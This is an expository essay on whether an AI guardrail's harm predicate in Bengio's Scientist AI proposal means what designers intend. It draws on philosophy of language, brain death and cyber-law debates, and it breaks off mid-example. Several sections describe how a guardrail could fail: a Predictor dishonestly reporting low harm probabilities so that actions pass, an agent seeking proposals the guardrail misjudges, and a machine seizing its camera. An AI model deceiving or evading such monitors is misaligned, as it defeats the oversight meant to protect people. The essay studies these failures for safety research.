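# Whether an AI world model means what people mean by harm

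## How a Scientist AI is asked about harm

A Scientist AI is a proposed type of AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators, many of them at the Montreal research organisation LawZero, have developed the idea in papers and posts since 2024. One of its main uses would be to check other AI systems. Before an AI agent acts, or before an answer reaches a user, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that harm will follow, and a fixed rule blocks the action or answer if the estimate is too high.

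Designers have to tell a Scientist AI what counts as harm. They might write "this action causes a casualty" or "this answer leads to damage to a water supply", and the system estimates the probability that the sentence is true. Such a sentence is called a harm predicate, written H below, and its intended reading is the set of situations its writers want it to cover. The probability is useful only if the variable the system uses for "casualty" matches the intended reading. This match is called grounding. Whether a Scientist AI would achieve grounding, especially in situations unlike its training data, is a separate question from whether its forecasts are accurate.

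### The Predictor and its data

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides a Scientist AI into a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The world model is a probabilistic account of what exists and what causes what. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives this idea a mathematical form built around one trained component, the Predictor.

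The Predictor, written Q, takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. It is trained to match a Bayesian posterior. The calculation starts from a prior, P₀, which gives every candidate account of the world some probability before any data come in, typically more to accounts with short descriptions. Each account is a causal model, in effect a program that computes every variable from its causes plus some randomness. Bayes' rule then multiplies each account's prior probability by the probability that account gave to the data, and rescales the results so that they total 1. If there are only two accounts, they start with equal probability, and the first gave the data four times the probability that the second did, they end at 80% and 20%. If the first puts the probability of an accident at 10% and the second puts it at zero,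 the posterior probability of an accident is the weighted average, 8%. No computer can do this calculation over all possible programs, so Q only approximates the posterior, written Pₙ for a dataset of n records. The authors expect the approximation to improve with computing power.

Every query concerns statement-variables, which are true-or-false variables that are each named by a sentence in natural language. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" names one. "Hello!" does not, because it is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'" does. Most statement-variables are latent, meaning that nobody observes them directly and the system infers them because they help explain what people do observe. Other people's beliefs and intentions are latent, and so is most of what people would want to ask a forecaster about.

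The training data come in two forms. A communication act records that somebody asserted something, with the source and date, but not whether the assertion is true. The paper's example is a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. A statement in factual syntax asserts something about the world itself, such as "The Earth orbits the Sun". Only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements may be written in factual syntax, and everything else is recorded as a communication act. The paper sets requirements for this processing but does not supply a finished algorithm.

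The system also uses factual syntax to state hypotheses. Whenever a record shows that someone claimed X, training must include "X is true" among the latent variables that could explain the record. Bengio gave the example of a flat Earth in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. However many people claim that the Earth is flat, a group with false beliefs explains the records better than a flat Earth does, because it also fits everything else in the data about the planet. A user can then ask in factual syntax whether the Earth is flat and get the probability that it is, whereas an ordinary language model gives what a person would be likely to say.

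In the same interview, Bengio said that on most topics, including what people actually want, communication acts are usually the only data. This is mostly true of harm words. Under the 2026 definitions, a nurse's note, a news report and a court filing about an injury are all communication acts, and the injury is a latent variable behind them. Bengio and colleagues caution that writing a latent variable in factual syntax only marks it as a fact about the world, to be inferred from evidence. Its meaning still has to come from the wider pattern of data, which they call semantic anchoring.

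### The guardrail

The guardrail is the rule that decides whether an answer goes out. It compares two futures, one in which the system releases its answer and one in which it abstains, and withholds the answer if release raises the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α. In symbols, with c for the context of deployment and q for the answer:

```
Δ = max{ 0, logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(abstain)) }

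withhold q if Δ ≥ α,     where logit p = ln( p / (1 − p) )
```

The "do" marks an intervention. The calculation sets the output directly and works out the consequences, without treating the output as evidence about anything that happened earlier.

Suppose a factory manager asks for a schedule for venting solvent vapour at night. The building next door is recorded as empty, but workers without residence permits sleep there, and the vapour would injure some of them. They would stay away from hospitals, no inspector would come, and nobody would record the injuries. The designers' harm predicate, H, is "the factory's emissions injure someone this month". Let the probability of H be 0.1% if the system abstains and 5% if it releases the schedule, and let α be 1. The logits are −6.91 and −2.94, so their difference, Δ, is 3.96, which exceeds α, and the guardrail withholds the schedule. If the second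 probability were 0.2%, Δ would be 0.69 and the system would release the schedule.

Working in log-odds makes the rule strict about rare harms and lenient about likely ones. With the same α, a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% blocks an answer (Δ is 1.10), while a rise from 30% to 50% does not (Δ is 0.85). The rule also applies to only one answer at a time. Ten answers that each doubled the odds of H would all pass, and if their effects compounded, they would multiply the odds about a thousandfold. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold for the whole course of a deployment, and say that designers must check or assume that the guardrail stays within it. They also assume that abstaining is the cautious choice, which would be wrong for an urgent medical question, for example.

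H appears in this arithmetic only as the name of a variable, so every step remains valid even if that name is attached to the wrong variable.

### Where H comes from

The proposal's treatment of H has changed over two and a half years. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), Bengio started from the danger of confidently wrong predictions about harm and suggested that a system could learn to interpret sentences as formal random variables. That summer, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derived upper bounds on the probability of harm. They assume that someone has specified what harm means, possibly in natural language, and that the posterior over theories captures any remaining ambiguity. Each theory assigns its own probability to H, so they treat a disagreement about what "harm" covers like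 any other disagreement between theories.

The 2024 paper is not quite consistent about how to specify harm. Its introduction says that developers need not write down a safety constraint if they can build a process that generates data about harm, but it leaves that process to future work. Its closing list of open problems calls labelling many examples by hand impractical and includes the question of how to turn a written specification into a random variable. The paper's experiment avoids the difficulty, which is reasonable for a test of the bounds. An agent picks among ten options with random payoffs, and harm is unambiguously defined as a payoff above a fixed number.

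Bengio repeated the open question for a general audience in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a post that accompanied the paper. His example of a written specification was Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a list of stated principles. He again suggested using a probability distribution over formal interpretations of the text, which would allow for several readings at once. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described a guardrail that computes the probability that a proposed action will cause various harms. They also warned that a capable agent's planning could amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions, and compared this to people obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose.

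By 2026 H has become a sentence in the same language as the data. Bengio and colleagues let designers choose any true-or-false event that the Predictor's language can express, and they regard the choice as a normative one that humans should make. Their examples include a system taking actions that "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect or retrain it, a concentration of resources beyond a specified threshold, and a severe mental-health harm to a given number of initially healthy users. The number of users is easier to specify than the meaning of "meaningfully", "severe" or "harm". For these words, they rely on the posterior to cover several interpretations, so that an interpretation under which an action is hazardous can move the guardrail towards refusal.

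They concede that an H that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but reply that H need not be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not the Predictor's training. That reply is fair for the Predictor on its own, but weaker when the guardrail must check a capable agent's proposals. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a smart enough agent could find proposals for which a separately trained guardrail gives the wrong answer. The agent could find some of these where H differs from its intended reading.

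### Four faults behind one number

In the factory example, the Predictor might put the probability of H after release at 0.2% instead of 5%. The schedule would then go out and people would be hurt. The 0.2% figure could have any of four causes, which require different repairs.

The Predictor may lack the facts. If nothing in its data indicates that anyone sleeps next door, the exact posterior may also be 0.2%. That figure could even be well calibrated, if about two in a thousand factories that look like this one on the available evidence would injure somebody. It is still a bad forecast, and better data would improve it. Bengio and colleagues' safety result does not cover harms from honest mistakes of this kind, since it compares the Predictor with the posterior on the available data and not with the truth.

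Alternatively, the data do reveal the sleepers and the posterior is 5%, but the network approximates it poorly. The network would then be poorly calibrated, and injuries would follow much more often than 0.2% of the time over many cases marked 0.2%. Under the 2026 paper's definition, the Predictor fails at "epistemic caution" on a query if Q lies within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while Pₙ is more than ρ away from the same end, where ρ is a chosen tolerance. With ρ at 1%, this query counts as a failure because Q (0.2%) is below 0.5% and Pₙ (5%) is above 1%. The paper proves that such failures become vanishingly rare as training goes on, but the proof depends mainly on the assumption that Q converges to Pₙ on the queries that come up in deployment.

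A dishonest report is another matter. Here the network's internal estimate is 5%, and it outputs 0.2% because a low number gets the schedule past the guardrail. The authors' main defence is a ban on any training signal that rewards or selects a Predictor for what its answers bring about. Their safety theorem then bounds the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor by a product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both are small, but neither is directly computable in practice. (Their own word "honest" covers calibration as well as the absence of strategy, so it spans two of the faults that need separating here.)

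Suppose a Predictor has ample data, good calibration and no strategy, but its variable for "the factory's emissions injure someone" follows whether an injury is recorded. Its forecast of 0.2% is the correct probability of a recorded injury, but the question was whether anyone would be injured. Only this fault is a failure of grounding. More computing power brings Q closer to Pₙ, but that does not help if the posterior's own variable for H follows records. Scoring past forecasts against injury statistics would not help either, because the statistics contain only recorded injuries.

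More data of the same kind may not help either. Bengio and colleagues considered this pair of readings in 2024. One theory holds that H is true when harm has occurred, and the other that H is true when someone has recorded harm. Their predictions are otherwise identical. As long as the recording process works, both theories give every observation the same probability, so even a million accurate records leave the ratio of their posterior probabilities equal to the ratio in the prior. If the process then misses an injury, the entry reads "no harm", as the second theory predicted, and the evidence shifts towards the wrong reading. Bengio and colleagues propose a cautious guardrail that continues to consider both theories at least until the first such failure.

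The 2026 design improves on that set-up by treating a report of an injury as a communication act and the injury itself as a separate variable in factual syntax. This rules out the crudest misreading, in which "injured" means "someone said so". But the variable could still stand for a similar fact about the world, such as "an injury bad enough to need a doctor". That may explain the hospital notes and news reports about as well as "an injury" does, while leaving out the people next door to the factory.

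A misreading like this also affects how rare dangerous Predictors are. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose harmful plan needs 10,000 wrong safety judgements. If each had a 1% chance of occurring and they were independent, the probability of all of them occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They note that their theorem does not assume independence, and the errors would not be independent if H were misread, because one wrong variable would lower the estimate in every case of unrecorded injury. They reply that a systematic misreading should clash with paraphrases, entailments and contradictions elsewhere in the data, and so reduce the Predictor's accuracy. They accept that competence with language does not guarantee that a latent variable has its intended meaning, and they list adequate semantics among the assumptions to test in any concrete implementation.

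## What people intend by "casualty" and "damage"

In the factory example, the Predictor's variable for "injures someone" tracked recorded injuries, while the designers meant all injuries. Calling that a misreading assumes that the designers' words referred to something definite for the variable to match. They plainly did in the case of workers breathing solvent vapour. In other cases it is harder to say what a correct variable would have to match.

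### Three things a variable could match

A variable for "casualty" could match present usage (how competent speakers apply the word now), an official definition (such as one in a statute or a military dictionary), or a considered verdict (what people would decide about a new case after learning the facts and thinking it over). These three usually agree, so it is easy to miss that they are different targets.

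Suppose a cyber operation against an army hospital shuts down the cooling in one ward, and ten soldiers get mild heat exhaustion and miss two days of duty. The operation also wipes the settings of the speech implants that three civilian patients rely on. Technicians had built those settings from recordings made while the patients could still talk, and no copy exists, so the three will never communicate again. The patients' bodies and the implants are physically unchanged. How many casualties did the operation cause?

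In ordinary usage, the casualties of an attack are the people it kills or badly hurts, so someone going by that meaning might well say there were none. The US Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms defines a casualty as anyone lost to the organisation through death, injury, illness or going missing, which gives ten. People who heard the whole story might settle on three, because the soldiers were back at work within days, while the patients lost something they can never recover. The last figure is only a guess, since nobody has a considered verdict until they consider the case, and the verdict may depend on who considers it and which facts they hear.

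Designers could aim at any of these targets, and could name one in the harm predicate ("a casualty as the Department of Defense defines it"). Usage and official definitions are easier to check, because a tester can ask speakers or consult the dictionary. But the considered verdict is probably closest to what designers want, since a designer who learned about the three patients would be unlikely to accept a guardrail that had predicted no casualties.

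Bengio and colleagues require a Predictor to have "semantic coverage", which means it must not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data deductively warrant doing so. This definition assumes that an intended reading exists, but there may not be one yet for some cases that nobody has foreseen.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". In his first example, someone sees a cat in the next room, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Speakers have never needed a rule for whether to call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Waismann makes the same point about gold, which chemists can identify by its spectrum. If a substance passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation,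 the existing definition would not settle whether to call it gold.

*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives a more exact definition. A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P applies. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can stipulate that a man is tall from 1.835 metres upwards because they know where the doubtful cases lie. With open texture, they don't know where the next doubtful case will come from, so they can't stipulate in advance how to settle it.

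A later paper, *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, faults Waismann for failing to separate semantic points from epistemic ones. The cat example does mix a question about evidence, whether there really is a cat next door, with a question about the word, whether a giant, resurrected animal would count as a "cat". The distinction matters for a Predictor too. More data can reduce its uncertainty about what is in the next room, but if nobody has settled what to call the giant animal, it can only forecast how people would settle it.

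Shapiro and Roberts also explain that many of these gaps appear when a word assumes that certain things always go together and a case arises in which they don't. Their example, borrowed from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, is "mother". For most of history the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and, adoption aside, usually reared it, so the word needed no further definition. Reproductive technology separated these roles, and it became fruitless to ask which woman is the real mother. A community can respond by deciding the new cases one way, letting the word take on several senses, or coining terms such as "gestational mother".

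The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied open texture to rules. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, he imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. According to Hart, the rule-makers could not foresee every combination of facts, so their aim was itself incomplete. They had chosen quiet over cars, but had not considered whether quiet mattered more than children's toys. Whoever decides about the toy car therefore makes a new choice, which settles part of what "vehicle" means in this rule.

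Hart objects to avoiding such choices by fixing a few features of the clear cases as the permanent meaning of the word. He argues that this settles future questions before anyone knows what they are, and forces people to include cases they would have wanted to leave out. He thinks the danger varies with the subject. A rule against killing works well because very few circumstances make people think differently about a killing, and they can list most of the exceptions, such as self-defence. Lawmakers leave the details of "reasonable care" to courts, because so many situations call for care and involve so many competing interests. On this view, a harm predicate about deaths is easier to define in advance than one about "severe" harm or actions that "meaningfully reduce" human oversight, which are among Bengio and colleagues' examples. Courts and regulators also have an advantage over a guardrail,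 because they can decide an unforeseen case when it arrives, while a guardrail has to produce a number before anyone with authority has decided.

Hart thought that every usable rule has a core of clear cases. His contemporary Lon Fuller doubted that language alone could fix even that core. Fuller imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether a rule against vehicles in the park covered it without asking what the rule was for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, adds that Fuller meant the purpose a reasonable person would see in a rule, which can differ from what its drafters had in mind.

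Cases like the truck also arise for harm words. A firefighter who breaks down a door has damaged it in the plain sense of the word, but few designers would want a guardrail to stop her. So present usage and the considered verdict can differ even about a familiar event. Anyone writing a harm predicate would have to state the purpose in the sentence or rely on the Predictor to infer it.

### Who counts as dead

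Some of the trouble with "casualty" is ordinary ambiguity. In the American military sense, a regiment with 400 casualties may have 60 dead, with the rest wounded, sick or missing, but a newspaper reader may take the same figure to mean 400 deaths. British road statistics count anyone killed or injured, however slightly, as a casualty. A Predictor has to tell these senses apart from context, as people do. Designers can help by writing "kills someone" instead of "causes a casualty". That removes the ambiguity but leaves some open texture, because there has also been a case that nobody foresaw when using the word "dead".

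Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of each other. Mechanical ventilators then made it possible to keep air moving through the lungs of patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. Their hearts went on beating, so by the usual test they were alive.

In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher published "A Definition of Irreversible Coma", which proposed such a coma as a new criterion for death. The patient had to show no response to any stimulus, no movement, no attempt to breathe without the ventilator and no reflexes. A flat electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, served as confirmation. Doctors had to rule out hypothermia and sedating drugs, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. They could then declare the patient dead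 while the heart was still beating, and switch off the ventilator afterwards. American states began to write a brain criterion into law in 1970. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981, a model statute, a person is dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain.

A predictor trained only on records from before ventilators might represent "dead" with a variable for a heart that has stopped for good, or with one for a brain that has stopped for good. Either would fit practically every death in the data, but they give different answers for a patient on a ventilator whose brain has stopped for good and whose heart still beats. For such patients, usage in 1967 matched the heart variable and the committee's verdict a year later matched the brain variable, although nothing about the patients had changed.

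The committee may have discovered that these patients had been dead all along, or it may have decided to count them as dead. Many philosophers hold that words like "gold" refer to whatever natural kind the familiar samples belong to, and that scientists can discover the boundary of that kind. If "dead" works like that, a model with good enough biology could have classified the patients correctly before the committee did. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes, only some of them scientific, as when cooks group tomatoes with lettuce even though biologists group them with oranges.

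The Harvard committee gave two practical reasons for replacing the old criterion: these patients were a burden on their families, on hospitals and on people who needed the beds, and the old criterion led to controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. The committee could use physiology to determine which functions had stopped and whether they would return, but not how much weight to give to families or transplants, so at least part of its conclusion was a choice. Others have since chosen differently. New Jersey's 1991 statute makes an exception for people whose religious beliefs reject the brain criterion, so a patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in another.

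### Whether deleted data are damaged

"Damage" used to involve both physical breakage and loss of function, because a machine that stopped working generally had something broken inside it. Through software, an intruder can now disable a power station's controls or empty a database without breaking any component. Lawyers and governments have argued for more than a decade about how the laws of war apply to such operations, and their disagreements are unusually well documented.

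Formally, the argument concerns the word "attack" in international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. Lawyers conventionally judge whether an act is violent by its consequences, which are death or injury to people and damage to or destruction of objects. A commander planning an attack must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage and call the attack off if the harm would be excessive. An operation that falls short of an attack does not have to pass that test, though it still may not target civilian objects.

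The *Tallinn Manual*, which legal experts published in 2013 and expanded as *Tallinn Manual 2.0* in 2017, applies this approach to computers. A cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the experts would count a loss of function as damage if the repair required replacing physical components. Most also said that data are not an "object", because nobody can see or touch them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the wider view that disabling an object is enough, whether with a bomb or with code. It has called the status of civilian data unresolved, but argues that excluding essential data such as medical and tax records would leave a serious gap in protection.

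In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Biggio and Kastelic (2026) count 36 states that had published positions on international law in cyberspace by the end of 2025. Of these states, 24 mention "attack" in their positions, and only 11 states have addressed the question of data.

| Question | Narrower reading | Wider reading | Undecided or silent on the point |
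|---|---|---|---|
| Does an attack require physical harm? (24 states) | 6: yes | 12: no, loss of function can be enough | 6 |
| Are data an object? (11 states) | 2: no | 7: yes | 2 |

States within each group also differ. Israel counts a loss of function only when physical damage causes it or when it is a step towards expected physical damage, as when cutting the power to a military airfield makes an aircraft crash. France counts any operation after which equipment no longer provides its service, even temporarily and reversibly. Costa Rica would accept that encrypting data with ransomware can be an attack. Denmark, on the narrower side, accepts that an operation against data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical objects. This test might cover the three patients with speech implants, but not a wiped archive whose loss hurt nobody physically.

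Biggio and Kastelic compare two imaginary operations against data centres to show what follows from the disagreement. In the first, malware in a power grid's control system sets off failures that end in fires. Both sides call this an attack because buildings and servers burn, but only the wider reading also counts the stored social security records as objects that were hit. The same disagreement would affect a harm predicate with a threshold, such as "damage above a given amount". The second operation disables a centre and deletes its data without physical damage, and the two sides disagree about whether it is an attack at all.

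The dispute is still open in 2026. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes operations that have cut power to hundreds of thousands of people and disrupted banking and water supplies. In it, the ICRC asks states to discuss the limits on activities that cause "non-physical damage or destruction". Under that wording, loss of data or service already counts as damage, but a government that defines damage more narrowly need not accept this.

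A Predictor could learn all of these positions and correctly forecast what each government would say about a wiped database. That would not settle whether the database "was damaged", because the answer depends on whose definition is used. Designers can address this particular gap by adding "including loss of function or data" to the harm predicate, but only because people have already found the gap and argued over it.

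### How far people share their concepts

States have interests in how the law turns out, so their disagreements may exaggerate how much ordinary speakers differ. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured the differences for words with less at stake. The researchers recruited 1,799 people in the United States, half to judge animals and half to judge politicians. Each participant got one target word, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question appeared twice so that the researchers could tell real differences between people from careless answers. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

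People gave the same answer the second time in 88% of cases. For each word, a statistical model grouped participants with similar patterns of answers, favoring fewer groups unless the answers supported more. It found 5 to 13 groups for the animal words and 9 to 19 for the politicians. Two people shared a concept, in the study's sense, if they belonged to the same group. The chance of this for two randomly chosen people was 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians, depending on the word. In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the number of groups was similar.

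People were asked about similarity and features, so these figures do not show that they disagree about which birds are finches. Two people can differ about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still call exactly the same birds finches. Celeste Kidd, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, presumably because they have never lifted one. Those people would still easily recognize a penguin. A harm predicate depends on which events the word covers, and the study offers only indirect evidence about that. An older finding that Marti and colleagues cite is more relevant. The linguist William Labov varied the height and width of drawn containers and asked people what to call them. People disagreed more about the odd shapes than about typical cups and bowls.

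Participants expected about two-thirds of the others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Even when almost nobody else gave the same answer, most of those who gave it thought they were in the majority. If designers are like these participants, a team could write the harm predicate "damage", feel sure that everyone reads it the same way, and never ask whether it includes a wiped database.

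### When a model can still be wrong

People may have no single reading of "casualty" that a model could match for a patient on a ventilator in 1967, or of "damage" for a database that an intruder has emptied. Near-certainty either way would then be unjustified, and a cautious guardrail would have to account for several readings. It makes little sense to ask for perfect grounding in such a case until somebody decides what the word covers.

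Human disagreement excuses only some of a model's errors about harm. All 18 states that have taken a side on "attack" would agree that a data centre is damaged if it burns down. People react strongly and similarly to much serious harm, and few circumstances change their reactions, as Hart observed of killing. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Hilary Putnam separately worried that past evidence may not determine what a word means even when all speakers agree. If a model learned a wrong variable for that reason, human disagreement would not excuse the error.

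The factory is a case of this kind. Anyone who knew about the workers next door would readily say the vapour had injured them. A Predictor whose variable follows records gets this wrong by present usage, by any official definition its designers would be likely to adopt, and by the judgement people would reach after thinking about it.

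## Ontology identification and ontological crises

A designer would have to find the variable that the Predictor uses for "the factory's emissions injure someone" and examine it to discover that it tracks recorded injuries. Training produced that variable along with the rest of the world model, which may divide up the world quite differently from the way people do. A model's ontology is the set of entities, properties and variables it uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the task of locating an intended concept in a model whose ontology nobody knew in advance.

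Even a designer who succeeded might have to start again later, because a system that keeps learning can change its categories.

### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

The best-known illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, who imagined a machine with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The fullest account is *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a wiki he started. Unlike contested words such as "harm", "diamond" seems to have an exact definition: carbon atoms, each covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

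A programmer who wants to give the machine this definition may not know what carbon ultimately is. A carbon atom's nucleus has six protons, which consist of quarks, but quarks may consist of something else. Even if she knew all of physics, she might not know how the machine represents carbon, and then she couldn't say which part of its model the definition applies to.

Suppose she requires every hypothesis the machine considers to describe a universe of classical atoms. Carbon atoms appear in the model as objects of type 6, each with a list of the atoms bonded to it, and a short program measures the amount of diamond by counting the type-6 objects that have exactly four type-6 neighbours. The count works in every universe the machine can consider, but the real universe isn't among them, because real atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. When experiments reveal this, the machine can't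 give up classical atoms. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the machine's camera. The machine then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. It doesn't count the diamond in an ordinary ring, which on this hypothesis is only part of the simulation.

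A person who learned the same physics would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along and keep counting diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has proposed a formula for it.

The programmer could instead let the machine consider any program that predicts what its camera will show. The most accurate program might contain an excellent model of the world, but she would understand only its output, the predicted images. The program might even work by simulating a universe in which an advanced civilisation calculates the next image. She would have no general rule for where to look for diamonds in such a program.

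Since she does understand the images, she might define the goal as seeing more pictures of diamonds. The machine could achieve that by taking control of the camera and feeding it pictures of diamonds.

A more promising approach is to restrict the hypotheses to causal models, supply labelled pictures of diamonds, and tell the machine to make more of whatever caused them. But each picture has many causes, including the stone that reflects light, the camera that records it, and the person who decides that it shows a diamond. If the labels are all correct, "diamond" and "something a labeller would take for a diamond" fit the pictures equally well, even though a good imitation fits only the second description. More pictures won't separate the two unless they include an imitation that somebody has identified as fake. Injuries and recorded injuries are hard to tell apart for the same reason. Arbital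 suggests that the machine could ask its programmers when several matches remain, but notes that it would then have to identify the programmers, and its variable for "programmer" might be ambiguous in the same way.

Locating carbon also leaves a choice about which atoms to count as carbon. A machine that has learned about neutrons will find that carbon-14 has two more of them than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds. It must then either count carbon-14 diamond as diamond or exclude it. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. When people break minds down into parts such as empathy, planning and recursive language, they find that a chimpanzee has some of these and lacks others. Even if they knew everything about its brain, they would still have to decide how much to care about it.

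A commenter on the article objects that the whole puzzle comes from writing the definition by hand. A system that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same learning process after its physics changed, and its beliefs about the word would probably adjust along with its other beliefs. This objection is strong for a Predictor, which infers the meaning of the sentence H from data. Better medicine could improve its model of injuries and its understanding of "injury" together, and it would not reach the absurd conclusion about a giant computer. But the difficulty with labelled pictures would remain, because a learning process that picked the wrong cause under the old physics could pick the corresponding wrong cause under the new one.

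### Concepts in people's own models

People's concepts belong to models too. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values are functions of latent variables in people's own models of the world. A woman whose friend went missing ten years ago may want him to be happy whether or not she ever finds out, and a comforting lie would not give her what she wants. "Friend" and "happy" are variables in her model of the world, not sense data or arrangements of particles, and she had them long before she learned any physics.

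Wentworth defines the pointers problem as the question of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. Some latent variables have no counterpart. A person can want ghosts to be happy, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for her. Trees are an easier case because even an alien with a very different model would notice that studying one tree tells it something about other trees, so it would find a similar concept useful.

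"Broken bone", like "tree", matches something a Predictor would represent, but not every harm word does. A nineteenth-century doctor might have written a harm predicate about causing hysteria, a diagnosis that psychiatrists later abandoned. The patients had real symptoms, but a Predictor with modern medical knowledge would have no single condition to match the word. Some current terms for mental-health harms could also turn out to match no single condition.

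Wentworth also describes how an AI could learn the wrong variable from people's choices. The AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds, some with a genocide under way, and asks her to rank the worlds. She ranks a world lower if she sees mass graves, but most such pictures come from news reports, so she overlooks the worlds in which nobody reports the killing. The AI may then conclude that she objects only to reported killings. Asking her to rank the AI's proposed actions directly would not fully solve the problem, because she can't foresee all their effects and some actions may not fit into her model of the world at all. A premodern thinker's model, for example, would have had no place for genetic engineering.

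An AI that has to serve someone's values will inherit her mistakes if it uses her model of the world, but if it uses a better model, the things she cares about may have no exact equivalent in it. This problem is easier to manage for a guardrail, because its harm predicate H uses only a few concepts and designers can choose ones that are likely to have equivalents in a better model. But they can't write a harm predicate about something they don't yet have a concept for.

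### Carrying a definition into a new model

An ontological crisis happens when a system replaces the categories in which someone defined a term, so that the definition no longer applies to the states in the system's model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a method for translating the definition into the new categories. He applied it to an agent's utility function, which assigns each state of the world a number for how desirable it is, but the same mathematics works for a function that assigns a degree of harm.

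In de Blanc's models, the world is in one of a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent then gets an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of moving between states. Another matrix, A, lists the probabilities of each observation in each state. The old model has T₀ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ and A₁. The utility function U₀ is defined only on the old model's states.

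The method looks for a probabilistic map, φ, that describes each new state as a mixture of old ones, such as 80% like one old state and 20% like another. A companion map, φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones, although it need not be an exact inverse. To test a pair of maps, one translates a new state into old states, predicts the result of an action with the old model, and translates that result back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The same test applies in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about observations.

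Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D below, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and is zero when they are identical. The best maps are those with the smallest total divergence. Each new state then gets the average value of the old states in its mixture:

```
choose φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

    Σₓ D( T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ )  +  D( A₁ ‖ A₀ φ )
  + Σₓ D( T₀ˣ ‖ φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ )  +  D( A₀ ‖ A₁ φ⁻¹ )

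then, for each new state s,

    U₁(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) · U₀(o)     summing over old states o
```

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each observation term, which gives matrices that can't be multiplied together. The version above follows his description in words.)

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran ten searches, each starting from a random point and improving the maps in small steps. The best result matched each end to the same end in the old model and split the middle one of the five squares almost evenly between the two old middle squares. The right end kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people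 would expect. This was an easy test, though, because the agent could see the right end in both models.

### A patient who is neither alive nor dead

The method gives a stranger result when a new state has no obvious counterpart. Suppose a system's old model has two states for a patient, alive and dead, with harm values of 0 and 1. Doctors then learn to cool badly injured patients until their hearts and brains stop. They can revive 70% of these patients later, and the other 30% die. The new model adds a third state, suspended.

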